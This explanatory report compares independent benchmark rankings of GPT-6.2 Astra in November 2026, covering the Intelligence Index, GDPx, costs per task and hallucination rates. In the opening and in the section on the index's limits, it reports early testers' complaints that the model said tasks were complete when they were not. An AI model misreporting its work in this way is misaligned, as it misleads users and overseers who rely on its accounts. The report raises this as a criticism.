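# Independent benchmark rankings of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026

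## The model, its rivals and the terms used to rank them

GPT-6.2 Astra is an AI model that OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. Outside testers disagreed on its rank. On launch day, Artificial Analysis put it second on an index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On November 26, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it first, with Fable 5.2 second, on the firm's own test of expert work (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Many people who tried the model on their own projects disliked it. The day after the launch, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers had seen it get stuck in unproductive loops, say tasks were complete when they weren't, and give confusing replies.

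These verdicts are based on different evidence. The Artificial Analysis index averages scores from nine sets of tests, which range from factual recall to research-level physics. GDPx consists of 206 tasks so hard that no model has reached 20%. The early testers described their experience of working with the model.

### The release and the model family

OpenAI sells its models in named tiers. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it offers Astra for customers' hardest projects and Sol, the cheaper tier, for everyday work. The first Astra, GPT-6 Astra, came out in early September 2026. Two cheaper tiers, Sol and Luna, followed on September 22 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers who report how much GPT-6.2 Astra has improved are therefore comparing it with GPT-6 Astra,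 which is about eleven weeks older.

Developers pay to use these models by the token, a unit of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. They pay one rate for input, the text a model reads, and a higher rate for output, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. This is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's $10 and $50. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same list price as GPT-6.2 Astra, after Anthropic cut it by 20% eight days earlier, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

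The price of cached input, which is text that OpenAI has stored after processing it in an earlier request, fell further, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. Long projects gain most from this cut because they reuse the same files and instructions many times. GPT-6.2 Sol kept its predecessor's price of $2 and $10, a quarter of Astra's. Artificial Analysis found that it matched September's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task.

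### Rivals and testers

Astra's closest rival is Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, which either beats it or comes just behind it. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, explains that Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all eligible users, while Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorized organizations. The rankings use Fable, whose safeguards can lower its scores on tests in those fields.

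Claude Opus 5.5, a less powerful Anthropic model, led the current version of the Intelligence Index when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version on October 27. It also led GDPx when SemiAnalysis launched that benchmark on November 1, less than three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared.

Google's entries are Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Kan and colleagues placed Neon sixth on GDPx, just behind Carbon, though some users had declared Neon the best model in the world. Testers disagree about Carbon's position, as they do about Astra's. Artificial Analysis has Carbon one point above Opus 5.5, while the early-November leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site has Opus 5.5 ahead, 12.0 to 10.9.

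Artificial Analysis is a firm that runs AI models through a standard set of tests and publishes their scores, speeds and prices. SemiAnalysis is a research firm and newsletter publisher, first known for covering the chip industry. Implicator is a news outlet that covers AI and reports on tests run by others. It ran none of the November tests.

### Benchmarks and composite indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. One example is GDPx, which SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialist partners. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. A composite index is an average of several benchmark scores, with weights that the tester chooses. The main example here is the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how it is calculated. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge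 each count for a quarter of the index, and each quarter contains two or three benchmarks.

The weights matter a good deal when models have similar scores. A 10-point gain on a benchmark adds 1.5 points to an index if the benchmark's weight is 15%, but only half a point if its weight is 5%. Dividing the index into equal quarters is reasonable, but a company that wants a model only for programming would weight the same nine results very differently. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric.

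The questions in a public benchmark, or even the answers, may already be in a model's training data, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. A private test set avoids this because the tester keeps the tasks or the answers unpublished. In its October revision, Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the index onto benchmarks with private test sets and dropped the public questions from its test of factual knowledge. However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes.

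### Agentic tasks, harnesses and reasoning effort

In older benchmarks, a model mostly answered questions and was graded on each reply. Many current benchmarks use agentic tasks, which a model does in many steps, using tools to edit files or run programs, for example. In AA-Briefcase, one of the largest parts of the Intelligence Index, the model receives an assignment from a simulated multi-week business project, along with many spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts and other records. It has up to 500 turns to produce the finished files.

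To open a spreadsheet, a model needs a harness, which is the software that gives it tools, passes it the task and collects its work. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a harness called Stirrup, which lets the model run commands on an isolated computer with no internet connection. The model submits its files by calling a "finish" tool. Graders ignore any files it leaves out of that call, so a model can lose points for work it completed but didn't submit.

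The choice of harness can change a score drastically. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* contrasts the 62.7%, from the standard harness, with a nearly perfect result from a custom one. OpenAI reported 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering, and the highest level for GPT-6.2 Astra is "max". The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by having them draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, recorded what each drawing cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawings cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at the next level up and 88.71 cents at max. GPT-6 Astra's cost 18.37 cents at high effort and 63.21 cents at max.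 The new model was therefore 37% cheaper at high effort but 40% more expensive at max, despite its lower token price. These are single drawings, and a second attempt might cost noticeably more or less. Still, a price or score for GPT-6.2 Astra means little without the effort level. Artificial Analysis ranked the leading models at their top settings.

### Cost per task and the Pareto frontier

Cost per task is the price of all the tokens a model uses, divided by the number of tasks. It can differ widely between models with identical price lists, because some models read and write far more than others to do the same job. Suppose that three invented models all charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and that a tester runs them on the same benchmark:

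| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per task | 25,000 | 125,000 | 50,000 |
| Output tokens per task | 20,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Input cost | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Output cost | $0.80 | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Score | 50% | 60% | 45% |

Model B costs five times as much per task as Model A, although their prices per token are the same. Its higher input cost is typical of agentic work. The harness sends the model the record of earlier steps at each new step, so a model that takes more steps also processes more input tokens.

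In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price and tied on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost roughly 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1. The two models also tied on the firm's index of coding agents, where GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% as much per task. Artificial Analysis attributed that saving to GPT-6 Astra using the fewest tokens of any agent in the index. The equal list prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are likewise a poor guide to the cost of a completed task.

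A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. In the invented example, A and B are on the frontier and C is not, because A scores higher than C at half the cost. Whether B's extra ten points are worth another $4 per task depends on what a failed task costs the buyer. The cheapest model in any comparison is always on the frontier, however badly it scores. On GDPx, the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is on the frontier at the very low end.

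The two testers agree more closely on value for money than on which model ranks first. Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models make up nearly the whole GDPx frontier. Artificial Analysis found that they make up most of its own frontier, with models from Anthropic and Meta making up the rest.

### OpenAI's own results and outside tests

OpenAI published its own benchmark results with the release, and press coverage often mixes them with outside testers' results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarizes the company's figures. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at under a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard results exclude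 nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, so the two scores may not cover exactly the same tasks.

A developer's figures can be accurate and still make its product look better than it is, because the developer decides which benchmarks to show and often which harness to use, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate. An outside tester runs every model under the same rules and has less reason to favour any of them, so its rankings are the better guide to how rivals compare. OpenAI announced a new high score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, and Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first there. OpenAI advertised better coding too, but Artificial Analysis measured no gain over GPT-6 Astra in its separate index of coding agents.

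Some results fall between the two kinds. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis includes it in the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI cites it to show that Sol comes within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. To interpret such a score, it helps to know who wrote the tasks, who ran the model and who chose to publish the result.

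Artificial Analysis published its ranking on the day of the release, so it presumably had access to the model beforehand. Keverenge reported that OpenAI answered the bad early reviews by suggesting that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, a few of the first assessments apply to a slightly different version of GPT-6.2 Astra from the one on sale.

### The November results by date

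- **November 1:** SemiAnalysis launches GDPx. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 12%, as Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report.
- **November 9:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2.
- **November 17:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2.
- **November 18:** Keverenge reports the early testers' complaints and OpenAI's reply.
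- **November 26:** SemiAnalysis ranks Astra first on GDPx with 19.3%, and calls it bad at software engineering.
- **November 27:** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds user feedback mostly negative, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceding that the company has more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

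## Artificial Analysis: second on the Intelligence Index

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, while Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59. Artificial Analysis announced Astra's result on November 17 as a gain of five points over GPT-6 Astra, which has 57. The published scores are whole numbers, so the true gap between Astra and Fable could be about two to four points.

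### From nine evaluations to one number

The index is a weighted average of the evaluation results, which Artificial Analysis first puts on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of the four categories has a total weight of 25%. "Repeats" is the number of times a model attempts each task.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Repeats | Scoring | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo score from graded criteria and pairwise comparisons | Yes |
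| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives completed; zero for breaking a guardrail | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | All-pass rate | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Tests and graded criteria; zero for failing a blocking check | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Pass only if every test passes | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Pass only if every test passes | No |
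| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | Correct final answer | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination (5%) | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | Correct final answer | No |

AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software. A model works in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It must meet a set of objectives without breaking any guardrail, a condition that is true at the start and must still be true at the end. A program then checks the state of the apps. A model that meets nine of ten objectives scores 90% on the task, or zero if it broke a guardrail.

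GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests how well a model reads long professional documents. Its 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, and a judge checks the answers against 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. An attempt counts only if the answer meets every criterion for its task, so a model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 26% of its attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the highest score on GDP.pdf, 33%, when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in October.

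Terminal-Bench-Science contains research workflows that scientists drew from their own practice. It has 19 tasks in the life sciences, 17 each in the physical and mathematical sciences, nine in engineering and eight in the earth sciences. The model types commands into a terminal and has up to 1,000 steps per task. CritPt consists of research-level physics questions whose answers are numbers, formulas or short programs. The full set has 70 problems, but the index omits 30 that could no longer separate the best models, because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts.

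HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made the selection. It has 500 questions that mainly require reasoning and 500 that mainly require knowledge, and models answer them without tools.

A benchmark's weight does not depend on its number of tasks, so individual tasks count very unequally. One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 75 questions in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience.

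Language models do much of the grading. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers on GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and GPT-6 Luna grades FrontierCode 2.0. OpenAI models are therefore the only language-model judges for 45% of the index by weight, and they are among the judges for AA-Briefcase, which makes up another 15%. This would be a problem if they favored answers from other OpenAI models. Such bias can have little effect on AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, where the judge mostly compares a short answer with the correct one. On GDP.pdf, the judge isn't told which model it is grading. Grading AA-Briefcase takes more judgment, and the firm uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google there to reduce such bias.

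### How an Elo score enters the average

AA-Briefcase gives each model an Elo score rather than a percentage. The score combines three kinds of decision that judges make about the files a model submits. They check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, choose which of two submissions has the better analysis, and choose which of two looks more professional. Artificial Analysis converts the pass-or-fail results into simulated matches between models so that they can count toward the Elo score. It fits the scores with a Crowd-BT model, a statistical method that allows for unreliable judges.

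An Elo scale has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000 and converts every score with this formula:

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Elo scores below 500 count as 0% and scores above 2500 as 100%. The October leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 1812, which converts to 65.6% and earns 9.84 of the 15 available index points.

An extra 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. On a conventional Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its comparisons. To close a three-point gap through gains on AA-Briefcase alone, a model would need 400 more Elo points, enough to beat its current version about 91% of the time.

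The 2,000-point range also affects how much differences in AA-Briefcase Elo change the index. With a 1,500-point range, each difference would count for a third more, though AA-Briefcase's listed weight would stay at 15%. Artificial Analysis says it may change these settings as models improve. It also freezes a model's AA-Briefcase score in the index when it adds the model. This keeps old index scores from changing when new models are added, but later comparisons can't correct a score that was a little too high or low.

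The pass-or-fail grading can miss unsupported citations, which matters for a model prone to making things up. The judges see the submitted files but not the source documents, and are instructed to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, without confirming that the source supports it. A criterion that includes the correct figure can still catch an invented one, but a plausible citation for a claim that no criterion covers would probably pass.

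### What version 5.0.1 changed

In November, Artificial Analysis replaced version 5.0 with 5.0.1. The weights and the nine evaluations stayed the same. The firm adopted CritPt's more robust grading and regraded every model on that benchmark.

The CritPt regrading probably made little difference to the ranking. GPT-6 Astra has 57 points, as it did in October. Opus 5.5 rose from 58 at the October launch to 59 in the November comparison, possibly because of the regrading. CritPt carries a tenth of the weight, so adding a full point to the index would take a gain of ten percentage points on CritPt. A much smaller gain could have moved the rounded score to 59 if the unrounded score was already just below 58.5.

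### Where Astra gained and where Fable leads

Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 on October 27, but three weeks later Astra's 62 placed second. The day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Carbon already had 60, so Astra's lead over Google is narrow.

Among the science and general components, Astra ranks first only on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI already led that benchmark in October, when GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The tasks are public, so they could end up in the training data of any of these models.

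Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt. OpenAI had held the lead in October, when GPT-6 Astra scored 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, and Opus 5.5 61%.

On HLE-Diamond, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both passed Opus 5.5. In October, Artificial Analysis had Opus first with 68%, GPT-6 Astra second with 64% and Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, third with 60%. By November 17, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra must have scored about four or more percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 about eight or more higher than Fable 5.1. Astra's improvement accounts for at least 0.4 of the five points it gained on the index.

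GPT-6 Astra matched Opus 5.5 at 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond but trailed it 50% to 58% on the knowledge half. GPT-6.2 Astra probably closed much of that gap by knowing more. It also came second to Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall directly.

Fable 5.2 thus leads on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and factual accuracy, which together carry 30% of the weight. To get a three-point overall lead from these alone, it would have to beat Astra on them by an average of ten percentage points, and by even more to offset Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science. Margins that large would be unusual between the top two models. In October, the leader was ahead by four points on HLE-Diamond and three on CritPt. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the other 55% of the index, which covers knowledge work, coding and the non-hallucination component.

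GPT-6.2 Astra showed no gain over GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index. If the coding quarter of the Intelligence Index didn't improve either, the other three quarters would have to rise by an average of 6.7 points to raise the total by five.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* labels the results of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback", which means that another Claude model can answer when safeguards stop the first. If the firm tested Fable 5.2 the same way, the model's score of 65 may include some work by another model. In that case, the score fairly reflects what a customer gets but slightly overstates Fable's own performance.

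### AA-Omniscience and the 59% hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models have no search engine or other tools, so they must answer from memory or decline. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The index uses two figures calculated from these marks:

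- **Accuracy** is the number of correct answers divided by all 3,000 questions.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, which also include those it declines or partly answers. If Astra answered 2,000 of the 3,000 questions correctly, for example, it would answer 590 of the remaining 1,000 wrongly and decline or partly answer 410. About 20% of all its responses would then be wrong.

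Non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, contributes up to 5 points to the index. Astra gets 41% of these, or 2.05 points, while Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, gets 4.45. If Astra's hallucination rate matched Carbon's and nothing else changed, Astra would gain 2.4 points. That would probably leave it just behind Fable 5.2, though it could put Astra ahead if the true gap between them now is near the lower end of its range.

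In practice, a more cautious Astra would also decline some questions it now answers correctly. Each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 index points, so if Astra lost ten percentage points of accuracy while lowering its hallucination rate to 11%, its net gain would shrink to 1.4 index points.

Guessing doesn't help Astra's rank, however. In the example above, Astra gives wrong answers to 590 of the 1,000 questions it doesn't answer correctly. If it answers a question it had declined and gets it wrong, it loses 0.005 index points. If it gets the question right, it gains 0.0033 points for accuracy but loses almost 0.003 for hallucination, because the same 590 mistakes are now a share of 999 questions instead of 1,000. The net gain is about 0.0004 points. At these numbers, a guess raises the index score only if it has a better than 93% chance of being right.

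The Claude models also guess a lot, so guessing probably doesn't explain Astra's second place. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for AA-Omniscience, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Shortly before Fable 5.2 came out, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. If one wrong answer cancels one right answer, Fable 5.1 must have gotten about 22% of the questions wrong. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, higher than Astra's. The same method gives Carbon an accuracy of about 59%.

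| | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index points, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | about 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | about 8.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, if two thirds of its answers are correct | 67% | about 20% | 59% | about 8.7 |

Hallucination therefore explains little of Fable's lead over Astra, unless Anthropic made Fable 5.2 much more cautious than its predecessor. It matters far more in the comparison with Carbon. Astra leads Carbon by two points overall despite earning 2.4 fewer points for non-hallucination, so it leads by about 4.4 points on the other 95% of the index.

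The share of wrong answers may matter more than the index to someone who can't easily check them. By the estimates in the table, Astra gives a wrong answer to about one question in five, and Carbon to about one in 20. Both would presumably do better with a search engine, which many products provide. Artificial Analysis also deliberately made the test hard by removing questions that most models could answer.

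### What the scores cost

The cost results are more favourable to OpenAI than the ranking. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol, which according to Artificial Analysis gained two points on GPT-6.1 Sol, reaches the same score for about 15% of that, or 94 cents. The other figures in this table are those that Artificial Analysis published in October:

| Model at max effort | Index score | Cost per task |
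|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 |

Sol costs roughly a quarter less per task than its predecessor although OpenAI didn't change the list price, so it must use fewer tokens or reuse more of its input from the cache. A company that can accept a score two points below Opus 5.5's could cut its bill by about 90%.

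GPT-6.2 Astra's saving is harder to predict from its prices. Artificial Analysis compares price lists using a blend of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. By that formula, the price of a million tokens fell 24%, from $7.70 for GPT-6 Astra to $5.88 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the new model used the same number of tokens in this mix, its cost per task would fall from $6.24 to about $4.77. But Willison's pelican drawings became more expensive at max effort, which suggests the new model may use more tokens.

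Anthropic and Meta are the only other companies with models on the cost-per-task Pareto frontier. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is on it because it has the highest score. Meta's most likely entry is Muse Ember, a cheap model that scores 36 and costs a third as much per task as Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model with the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest score, so it is also on the frontier unless Fable costs less per task.

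The firm also draws a frontier that uses output tokens instead of dollars. OpenAI dominates it even more, with Fable 5.2 the only model from another company. OpenAI's cost advantage therefore comes both from low prices and from models that produce less text to reach a given score.

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task on an older version with different evaluations. On version 5, it cost $13.04 per task, making it the most expensive of the ten leading models. Artificial Analysis found that even at low effort it cost $4.47 per task, more than three times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort.

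### Scores at lower effort

The headline ranking compares models at their top effort settings, which many customers don't use. Artificial Analysis lists medium as the default effort for GPT-6 Astra and gives results for all five levels:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
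| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

At its default effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scores five points lower than it does in the ranking, a gap as large as the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Raising effort from high to max adds the last two points but takes more than twice the tokens and time. Extra effort doesn't always help, since GPT-6 Astra got its leading October score on CritPt at high effort rather than max.

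Effort matters even more for Opus 5.5, which scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, where each task costs about ten times as much. Two companies that use the same two models at different settings could easily disagree about which is better.

### Limits of the index

Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English, and tests image input, speech and other languages separately. Images play a small part in the index. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with a picture, and GDP.pdf includes images of the document pages for models that accept them. A model that can't process images still has to attempt all of those questions from the text. The index doesn't measure whether Astra would keep its place if the tasks were in Spanish or Hindi.

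It also tests models with almost no human interaction. In AA-Briefcase, a model can't ask the client what an instruction means or respond to comments on a draft. Each task is a separate run, and when a later task builds on earlier work, the model may receive standard files instead of its own, so its earlier mistakes don't carry over the way they would in a real project lasting several weeks.

Many early complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra concern problems such as confusing replies and claims to have finished work when it hadn't. Unfinished work would lower its score on the index, but there is no separate penalty for telling the user that the work was complete, and the judges who apply the AA-Briefcase criteria look only at the submitted files. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* includes a test of how models communicate, AA-PersonalityBench, but its results don't count toward the index,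 so Astra could deserve its score of 62 and still be unpleasant to work with.

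## SemiAnalysis: first on GDPx

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 19.3% on GDPx and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 16.4%, the reverse of their order on the Intelligence Index. Nearly all of Astra's lead comes from alignment, one of the benchmark's 11 domains, where models earn credit for behavior such as asking permission before acting.

### How the score is calculated

Nine of the 11 domains each have tasks from only one of SemiAnalysis's 14 partners. The table combines the list of partners on the GDPx site with the results Kan and colleagues reported at launch, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out.

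| Domain | Partners | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | GPT-6 Astra |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | GPT-6 Astra |
| Biology | LatchBio | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Software engineering | Datacurve | Gemini 4 Carbon, narrowly |
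| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | Muse Wonder Full |
| Finance | Living Context | None: almost every model at zero |
| Legal | Chakra | None: almost every model at zero |
| Alignment | Fleet | No model above 9.3% |

Quant trading is trading based on mathematical models. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, and alignment means trying to make AI systems behave as people intend.

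A model attempts each task three times, and its task score is the average. SemiAnalysis then gives equal weight to each partner within a domain and to each of the 11 domains. If a model averages 6% on Aria's chip design tasks, 12% on Arcverex's and 24% on Ergodex's, its chip design score is 14%, which adds about 1.3 points (14 ÷ 11) to its GDPx score.

This method keeps a partner that supplied many tasks from dominating its domain, but it makes some tasks count more than others. Datacurve's software engineering tasks carry 9.1% of the total weight, while each chip design partner's tasks carry 3.0%. The average domain has about 19 tasks. If one partner supplied them all, a model that solves one more of them on all three attempts gains about half a point overall.

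Some domains give partial credit, while others use binary grading, in which an attempt either passes or scores zero. Under binary grading, a legal memo that meets nine of its ten requirements can get no credit.

Finance and legal use binary scoring by default, and at launch Kan and colleagues found that nearly every model scored zero in both. These domains carry 18% of the weight but barely separated the models. If Opus 5.5 also scored zero in both, its overall score of 12.0% means it averaged about 14.7% in the other nine domains.

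The tasks are hard by design. On many benchmarks, the best model already scores above 50% at launch, which leaves less room to measure later improvements. Kan and colleagues call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them, but it still makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index.

A model can also score very low because the task is flawed, for example if the instructions leave out something the model needs. SemiAnalysis says several popular benchmarks use unfair tasks. It brought in specialists because it takes expertise to write fair finance and cybersecurity tasks that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time.

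That target could put older models at a disadvantage. If the partners tried draft tasks on GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 and kept the ones those models failed, the benchmark would overrepresent their weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would then score higher even if it were no better overall. Any such effect didn't stop Opus 5.5 from coming first at launch, ahead of models that the partners may never have used for screening.

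### Domains chosen by expected revenue

SemiAnalysis chose domains where it expects AI to make money. Kan and colleagues believe the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors where the best models earn back their high cost, rather than from the economy as a whole. They therefore left out government, real estate and insurance.

Other general benchmarks base their tasks on an industry's share of GDP or on O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Kan and colleagues consider this a mistake, and criticize both Agents' Last Exam and GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025, for doing it. They argue that many jobs in the wider economy already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2 and that a more powerful model would make little difference to them, so a benchmark full of such jobs would track progress at the frontier poorly.

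The objection is that this makes the score depend on a forecast of where the first trillion dollars will come from, which nobody knows yet. If government offices or insurers are among the biggest buyers, GDPx will have measured the wrong work, even if the partners wrote the tasks well.

The weights don't follow the forecast closely either. SemiAnalysis used expected revenue to select the domains but gave them all the same weight, so materials science counts as much as software engineering. Alignment is the hardest domain to justify by revenue, since few customers buy it as a separate product. It has commercial value, because a hospital can't use an agent that leaks patient records. But that is a reason to require good behavior in every domain rather than to give alignment one eleventh of the score.

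Every composite index involves some judgment of this kind. SemiAnalysis at least explains its choice. The GDPx site also lets readers compare models by domain, so a chip designer can ignore the legal tasks and an insurer can see that most of the benchmark has little relevance to insurance.

### Scores in early and late November

The best score rose from 12.0% to 19.3% in less than four weeks. The table gives the scores from the early-November leaderboard and the scores Kan and colleagues reported on November 26. A dash means that the model was not yet on the leaderboard or that the article's text does not give its later score.

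| Model | Early November | November 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 19.3% (1st) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 16.4% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% (1st) | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% (2nd) | 10.9% (5th) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 10.1% (6th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% (3rd) | – |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% (4th) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.2% | – |
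| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.3% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.9% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5.1. Carbon's score was the same on both dates, which suggests that SemiAnalysis didn't make the benchmark easier in between.

Carbon was the best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies also hold third and fourth place. Opus 5.5 is in one of those places if its score is still 12.0%. GPT-6.2 Sol is probably in the other, because OpenAI's older models had all scored below Carbon.

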